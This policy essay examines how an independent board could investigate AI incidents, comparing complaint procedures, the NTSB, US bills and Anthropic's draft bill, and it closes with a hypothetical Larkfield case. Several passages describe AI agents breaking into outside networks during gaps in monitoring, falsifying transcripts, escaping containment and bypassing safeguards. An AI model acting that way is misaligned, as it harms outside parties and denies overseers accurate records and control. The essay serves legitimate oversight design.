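But the demands that Johnston describes went well beyond who paid him, which OpenAI could have learned from a list of donors and any messages exchanged with Musk or his staff. OpenAI would learn much more about who had been complaining than about Musk's money from the names of former employees who had talked to a watchdog. The best evidence of OpenAI's purpose would be its internal messages about how it chose the recipients of the demands. It would also help to know whether it sent the same demands to groups that had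 supported the restructuring.

The subpoena's effects are clearer than its purpose. Johnston says insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation after news of the subpoena spread, and he suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation does. Landymore gives only his account of the refusals. A former employee who learns that OpenAI has asked for the names of everyone who spoke to the Midas Project also has a good reason not to contact the group. An agency that needs to know who funds a complainant can ask the complainant privately, without giving the respondent the names of the complainant's sources.

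Such fear would also distort the agency's figures. If fear cut the share of Larkfield's breaches that people report from 60% to 30%, ten breaches would produce three complaints instead of six, and Larkfield would appear to have become safer.

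## Designing a body that complaints can trigger but not control

An agency that ignored complaints to stay independent would lose many of its best leads. European law offers a compromise in which a complaint can oblige an authority to answer, but not to reach a particular finding.

### The right to an answer

In the UK, a government minister can designate consumer groups that may send "super-complaints" to the Competition and Markets Authority. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the group must argue that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The authority then has 90 days to publish a response explaining what it will do, if anything, and why.

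In 2009 the Campaign for Real Ale made a super-complaint about the "beer tie", under which many pubs have to buy their beer from the company that owns the building. The Office of Fair Trading, which handled super-complaints at the time, replied that it had found no competition problem that significantly harmed consumers. The campaigners challenged this decision before a tribunal, and the office agreed to consult the public and look again. In 2010 it reached the same conclusion, so the campaigners got two reasoned answers but not the finding they wanted.

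A list of designated groups keeps the number of complaints manageable. But the Larkfield engineer would not be on it, and a minister could leave out any group he found troublesome.

EU competition law lets anyone with a legitimate interest complain to the European Commission, but the Commission may set its own priorities. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), an Italian car dealer had complained after BMW's Italian subsidiary ended its dealership. The court held that the Commission did not have to investigate every complaint and could weigh how much the alleged breach mattered to the European market, how likely it was to prove the breach, and how much work that would take. But it had to examine the dealer's facts and arguments carefully and give reasons for a refusal, which a court could check.

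EU data-protection law gives individuals a stronger right, because an authority must handle every complaint and investigate it as far as is appropriate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that national courts must be able to review the authority's decision in full. In 2024 it ruled that an authority does not have to impose a fine or any other measure if none is needed. In that case, an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data without permission, and the bank had already disciplined her.

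In January 2025 the same court ruled on a man who had sent Austria's data-protection authority 77 complaints in about 20 months. The authority had refused to act on the latest one because it considered his complaints excessive. The court held that the number of complaints alone does not make them excessive and that the authority has to show that the person intended to abuse the system. If it can, it may refuse to act or charge a reasonable fee. The rule is sensible for AI too, since an engineer might send 20 complaints about an employer that had broken 20 separate promises.

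An AI board could combine these rules by accepting complaints from anyone and answering each by a fixed date, with reasons that a court could review. A campaign could still take up a lot of its time. If a reasoned answer takes five working days, the 200 complaints in the earlier screening example would keep four or five people busy all year, and the 360 that arrived after the campaign would need eight. The board should therefore be able to publish one answer to a group of identical complaints.

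### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as dams and roads. It created the Inspection Panel in 1993, after years of protest over a dam on India's Narmada river. The Panel's three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies, much as an AI investigator might ask whether a developer followed its own safety framework.

Suppose a Bank-funded road floods a village's fields. At least two villagers must complain together, or through a representative. They must say how the project has harmed them or is likely to, and how the Bank's failure to follow its policies contributed. They must already have raised the problem with the Bank's staff.

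Once the Panel registers the complaint, the Bank's managers have 21 working days to respond. The Panel then has another 21 to check whether the complaint is eligible, usually by visiting the village, and recommend whether to investigate. An investigation needs approval from the Bank's board of executive directors. Under rules from 1999, the board should give it without debating the complaint's merits, though it may question whether the complaint meets the technical criteria. After the investigation, the Panel reports to the board, the managers have six weeks to propose remedies, and the board decides what to do.

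The villagers can start this process, but they don't choose the investigators or approve the findings. The Panel's founding resolution barred the Bank's staff from joining the Panel until two years after leaving the Bank, and barred Panel members from ever working for the Bank afterwards. The second rule removes the hope of a future job at the Bank, which is harder to detect than past employment there. The resolution set no waiting period for people who had worked for campaign groups, but it disqualified members from any case in which they had a personal interest or had been significantly involved. This would have excluded someone who had helped the villagers write their complaint.

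In its first 25 years the Panel received roughly 130 complaints and investigated about a quarter of them. That is only about five complaints a year, so the procedure might not work for a board that received hundreds.

The most common criticism is that the Panel depends on the institution it investigates. In the 1990s the Bank's board refused or narrowed several investigations after managers or borrowing governments offered plans to fix the problems. The board adopted the 1999 rules in response. The Panel still cannot order a remedy, and the villagers cannot appeal. Since 2020 the villagers and the borrowing government have been able to choose mediation once the board has approved an investigation. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its policies. The villagers may get compensation sooner, but people affected by the Bank's next road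 have no finding to learn from.

The Panel also relies on people knowing that it exists and daring to use it. An AI board that got its cases only from complaints would have the same weakness.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The law requires the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the country, so it does not need a complaint to begin. It opens more than a thousand aviation cases a year with about 400 staff, who also cover major accidents on railways, roads and water. Most of the aviation cases involve small private aircraft, and the NTSB spends far less time on each than on an airliner crash.

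After a major crash, the investigator in charge at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team to the site and invites organisations to take part as "parties". Parties are organisations whose staff or products were involved and that can supply technical experts, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. The experts work in groups under NTSB staff, who collect the wreckage and records and interview witnesses. The parties may comment on the facts and propose conclusions, but NTSB staff write the analysis, and the agency's five board members vote on the probable cause. The members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

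The parties may not send lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers, so a family's lawyer cannot join the investigation, and the NTSB briefs families separately. It can also remove a party that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published its own account of the driver's behaviour.

This arrangement favours manufacturers over the families who may sue them. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) warned that parties facing lawsuits have a reason to steer an investigation, and advised the NTSB to use independent experts more. A manufacturer's engineers may be the only people who understand a damaged part, but they also learn early what the investigators have found. Congress has partly offset this advantage by barring the use of the board's reports as evidence in damages suits.

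An AI board could let Larkfield's engineers explain the server logs on the same terms, provided they took no part in the analysis. It should also keep the complainant's lawyers out of the analysis, but let the complainant suggest where to look.

The NTSB can criticise powerful organisations, even those that take part in its investigations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a legal right to take part in the board's aviation investigations. Yet after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board blamed the FAA's decision to let helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and the FAA's failure to act on warnings, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*.

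But the board can only recommend changes. *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that the board had been urging the use of equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are since 2008. A Senate bill to require it fell one vote short in the House of Representatives in early 2026. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that negotiators agreed in November to require the equipment on civilian aircraft, but they had not settled the rules for military ones, and Congress still had not passed the bill.

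The dispute has also given the NTSB a stake in its advice being proved right. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly attacked a House bill whose supporters claimed it met the board's recommendations. She was right to object if the claim was false, but a board that has campaigned for a device for years may be too quick to conclude that it would have prevented the next crash. Publishing the flight data lets others check that conclusion.

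### Proposals for AI incidents

According to METR's *Updates*, METR proposed a similar kind of investigation for AI in the outline it published on 28 July 2026, just before it went to OpenAI. METR wants developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them.

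METR wants the investigators to trace an agent's behaviour to its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models in similar situations to see whether the behaviour recurred. They would also search the training data for earlier examples. In an ablation test, developers would remove part of the data and see whether a model trained without it behaved differently. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but thinks a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

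The investigators who went to OpenAI the next day had much less access than this. They could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The proposal explains what good investigators would need, but METR cannot force a developer to provide it. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of an Anthropic report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions, but readers still have to trust that METR would have told them about a veto.

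Several people have therefore asked for government involvement. A coalition of AI policy groups urged the Trump administration to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Arnold and Llerena, whose article Common Dreams quotes, want a permanent federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel testimony and bring in experts such as METR. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about agent incidents to a Senate subcommittee in September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

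#### Two investigation boards

Two bills in Congress would create such a body. Senator Edward Markey's bill would set up an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members, which could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* notes that the board would also examine near-misses and failures of regulatory oversight, so it could criticise a regulator as the NTSB criticised the FAA. People could report near-misses through a voluntary, anonymised system.

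The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would create a board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to review major cyber incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and criteria for choosing incidents, and members would open a case by majority vote. The board could not punish anyone or assign legal blame.

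Requiring a vote to open an investigation makes it harder for complainants to force one, but easier for a developer's allies to block one. The NTSB avoids that problem with air crashes because the law requires it to investigate them. An AI board could be required to investigate the worst incidents and vote on whether to investigate the rest.

The board's place within CISA is also risky. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an earlier panel that reviewed major hacks, sat in the same government department. The Trump administration cut it in January 2025 and later eliminated a third of CISA's workforce, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). Congress would find it harder to ignore the closure of a board it had created by law, but a board without its own budget could still run out of staff.

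Both bills mainly cover cyber incidents. Larkfield's test of the wrong version harmed nobody and involved no break-in, so neither board would have an obvious reason to investigate it. As the two outlets describe them, the bills also don't oblige the boards to answer a complaint.

#### Licensed verifiers and emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would rely on regular checks by independent organisations, which the Commerce Department would license to verify what the largest developers do. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to the department. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general could also enforce if they opted in.

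*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill gives these duties to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but creates that official's office in a single line of its definitions. The post also lists the rules that the official would have to write, including those on the verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest, so much of the verifiers' independence would depend on rules that do not exist yet. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to House committees on 23 July.

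Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with emergencies. According to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, order companies to act against an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. The department could act quickly, but it would both make the accusation and rule on it.

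### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would leave that ruling to a judge. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ask a federal court in Washington to halt a dangerous model, and no other federal agency could halt one. The government would have to show an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports, citing Politico's copy of the bill, that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

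Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly assess the developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developers could pay them directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Wiblin describes how hard it would be to win such a case. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would prevent it. The judge would not defer to the department's expertise. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Keeping a model out of use for a year would take eight renewals. If each had a 90% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, the chance of winning all eight would be 43%. The real chance might be higher, because a judge who had granted one order would probably be more willing to grant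 the next. Each renewal would still give the developer another opportunity to win.

#### The objections

thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes comments on the bill from Nathan Calvin of Encode and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Calvin objected that the bill would require the court to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but not the harm that could result from refusing one. He thought the bill would protect the public less than existing law does. Bullock was less critical, calling it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways. He liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information, but pointed out that the government would not license the evaluators, who might then compete for business by offering developers the cheapest and least demanding checks.

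The draft would also override some state laws. One clause mentions the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but Wiblin notes that the leaked text does not connect this clause to the override. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that one cabinet secretary could not block every case by doing nothing.

#### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft turned ideas the company had published in June into legislative language for a few congressional offices. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, though "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". The thresholds came from California law. He pointed out that a court could also halt a developer's internal use of a model, and that developers would have to report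 any model that broke containment and got into outside systems. His statement appears with hostile commentary in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. In June 2026 US export controls forced it to halt access to two of its models for almost three weeks, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Wiblin, one of the bill's harshest critics, accepts that some officials would use broad powers to extract political concessions from the company.

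Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says the draft contradicts the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". That depends on whether the draft would be a strong law, which the critics dispute.

Giving the decision to a judge is the best part of the draft, because the official who accuses a developer should not also rule on the accusation. A short emergency order, with a hearing before a judge within days, would keep that protection and allow faster action. The draft is weaker on evidence, because if a developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and the evaluator misses the danger, the Commerce Secretary may have nothing to take to court. Cimino said that Anthropic was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping" and would revise the language on state law.

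On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill as an early, private draft. The bill competes with the FRONTIER Act and with a Senate bill that John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted.

### Which safeguards work against which kind of influence

None of these proposals combines a right to an answer with protection against complainants who try to steer the board. Seven safeguards could help, each against a different way of influencing the board.

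| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of own-initiative or random inquiries | Complaints filling the agenda | Managers postpone these inquiries when complaints pile up |
| Severity triggers | Campaigners or developers deciding which serious incidents count | The developer hides an incident or calls it minor |
| Investigators chosen by rota | Either side getting a friendly investigator | The list itself is one-sided |
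| Separate funding | Budget cuts as punishment | The legislature changes the law |
| Published declinations (reasons for refusing a case) | Accusations of a secret cover-up | The reasons are too vague to check |
| Review of refusals | The industry getting cases dropped quietly | Officials open weak cases to avoid a review |
| A separate decision-maker | Pressure on the investigator producing a penalty | The decision-maker sees only what the investigator collected |

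None of the seven stops one side from supplying all the evidence. A board needs the power to demand records to prevent this, and Markey's bill would provide that power.

**Random inquiries** are the only safeguard that finds breaches nobody has reported or noticed. In the earlier example, a secretive competitor of Larkfield committed ten breaches, and there was about a 20% chance that nobody reported any of them. Suppose those breaches occurred in ten of its 50 safety tests that year. If the board checked six tests at random and recognised any breach it saw, it would have a 76% chance of finding at least one. The chance that complaints and checks both missed every breach would be about 5%. The checks would also show the board how much its complaint figures understate the problem at each company.

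**Severity triggers** can be set too high or too low. A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, the most serious known incident of its kind. But a trigger that covered every escape from a test environment could overwhelm a board. According to Mother Jones, Axios' sources say that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed safeguards, most with no known harm. If there were 20,000 and the board could investigate 40 a year, it would have time for one in 500. A better trigger would be an agent getting into another organisation's systems without permission, because the victim can report it even if the developer does not.

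*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and healthcare also collect reports of near-misses, which investigators can study for patterns. The paper defines an incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm, so a board that used only that definition would overlook Larkfield's misleading safety report and would still need complaints to catch cases like it.

A rota stops anyone from choosing an investigator for a particular case, but it can't correct a biased list. If a board picks two investigators at random from a list of 12, four of whom strongly sympathise with campaign groups, there is a 9% chance that both will be sympathisers. If the list had ten sympathisers, the chance would be 68%. The board should therefore recruit people with different views and apply the conflict rules before each appointment.

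The board should have **separate funding** from a levy that all large developers pay according to their size, at a rate fixed for several years. A developer under investigation could not then reduce the board's income by withholding a fee. Nonprofit evaluators can use donations instead, and METR reported commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. But donors can have interests too, as the dispute over METR showed. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. The same rule would suit the board's outside experts.

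**Published declinations** protect both sides if the board names the developer only when the accusation is already public, and otherwise describes the case without identifying anyone. An innocent company that has been publicly accused then gets a public answer, and a private complaint does not damage its reputation.

**Whoever reviews the board's refusals** to open a case should also review a random sample of the cases it opens. Prendergast's model predicts that officials will give in to complainants if only their refusals are reviewed. The reviewer should be able to tell the board to reconsider a decision, but not tell it what to find.

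**A separate decision-maker** is the most important of the seven, because it limits the damage when the others fail. If campaigners or a developer have influenced the investigator, someone outside the inquiry can still notice that the evidence is weak. The drawback is that investigators can't enforce their own recommendations, just as the NTSB's can't make the FAA or Congress act. An AI regulator should therefore have to respond publicly to the board's report within a fixed time, such as 60 days, and explain why it rejects any recommendation.

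### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a board with all seven safeguards can investigate 40 cases a year and reserves eight of them for random checks. In August a campaign group accuses Larkfield of switching off the system that monitors its internal AI agents on the first three weekends of June. The group says an agent used the gap to break into a supplier's network, and that Larkfield's chief executive approved the shutdown to save money. It relies on two unnamed employees and wants Larkfield to stop using agents altogether. Its supporters send the board 3,000 copies of the complaint.

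The board records one complaint with 3,000 senders. On 10 August it orders Larkfield to keep its monitoring records. The supplier confirms that something got into its network in June, which would have triggered an investigation even without the complaint. The board accepts the claims about the monitoring and the break-in, but declines the one about the chief executive because nobody has pointed to a document showing that he approved it or a witness who heard him do so. It publishes its reasons. The group asks for a review, and the reviewer upholds the refusal but tells the investigators to reopen the claim if they find a record of his approval.

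Two investigators come up on the rota. Larkfield objects to one because she signed the group's open letter calling the company reckless, and the board replaces her with the next person on the list. The scope set by the board covers when the monitoring was off, who switched it off and why, and how the agent got into the supplier's network.

The investigators find that the monitoring was off on the second weekend, during a software upgrade, and on during the third. The break-in happened on a Wednesday, when the monitoring was working and sent an alert that nobody at Larkfield read for five days. The group was wrong about how the break-in happened, but the investigators have found a failure the group hadn't known about. The regulator's panel hears Larkfield's reply, orders the company to have someone read alerts at all hours, and rejects the demand to stop using agents.

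The inquiry could still mislead people about the first weekend. Larkfield deletes its monitoring records after 60 days, so those from before 11 June were gone by the time the board's order arrived. The investigators can report only that they could not establish what happened that weekend, and Larkfield may tell its customers that the inquiry found just one weekend without monitoring. A legal duty to keep such records for a year would have prevented this. The two employees' accounts can't make up for the missing records if one of them only repeated what the other had told him.

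The surviving records may also be wrong. In the Hugging Face attack, agents falsified some of the transcripts that investigators later relied on. If Larkfield's agent had changed the supplier's logs as well as its own, the supplier might never have noticed the break-in, and the severity trigger would have failed. The board would then have had only the group's account, including the group's mistake about how the agent got in.

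The regulator could also receive the report and do very little. The panel's order costs Larkfield money, and the company could spend months arguing over how many people it needs to read alerts. The board can publish and criticise the regulator's response, but it can't enforce the order itself.

The least visible failure would be a delayed check of another company. The Larkfield case is in the news, legislators are asking when it will finish, and the board needs two more people to read transcripts. It takes them from a random check of the secretive competitor and postpones that check until the following year. The competitor has no reason to object, and the campaign group doesn't know the board had planned the check.
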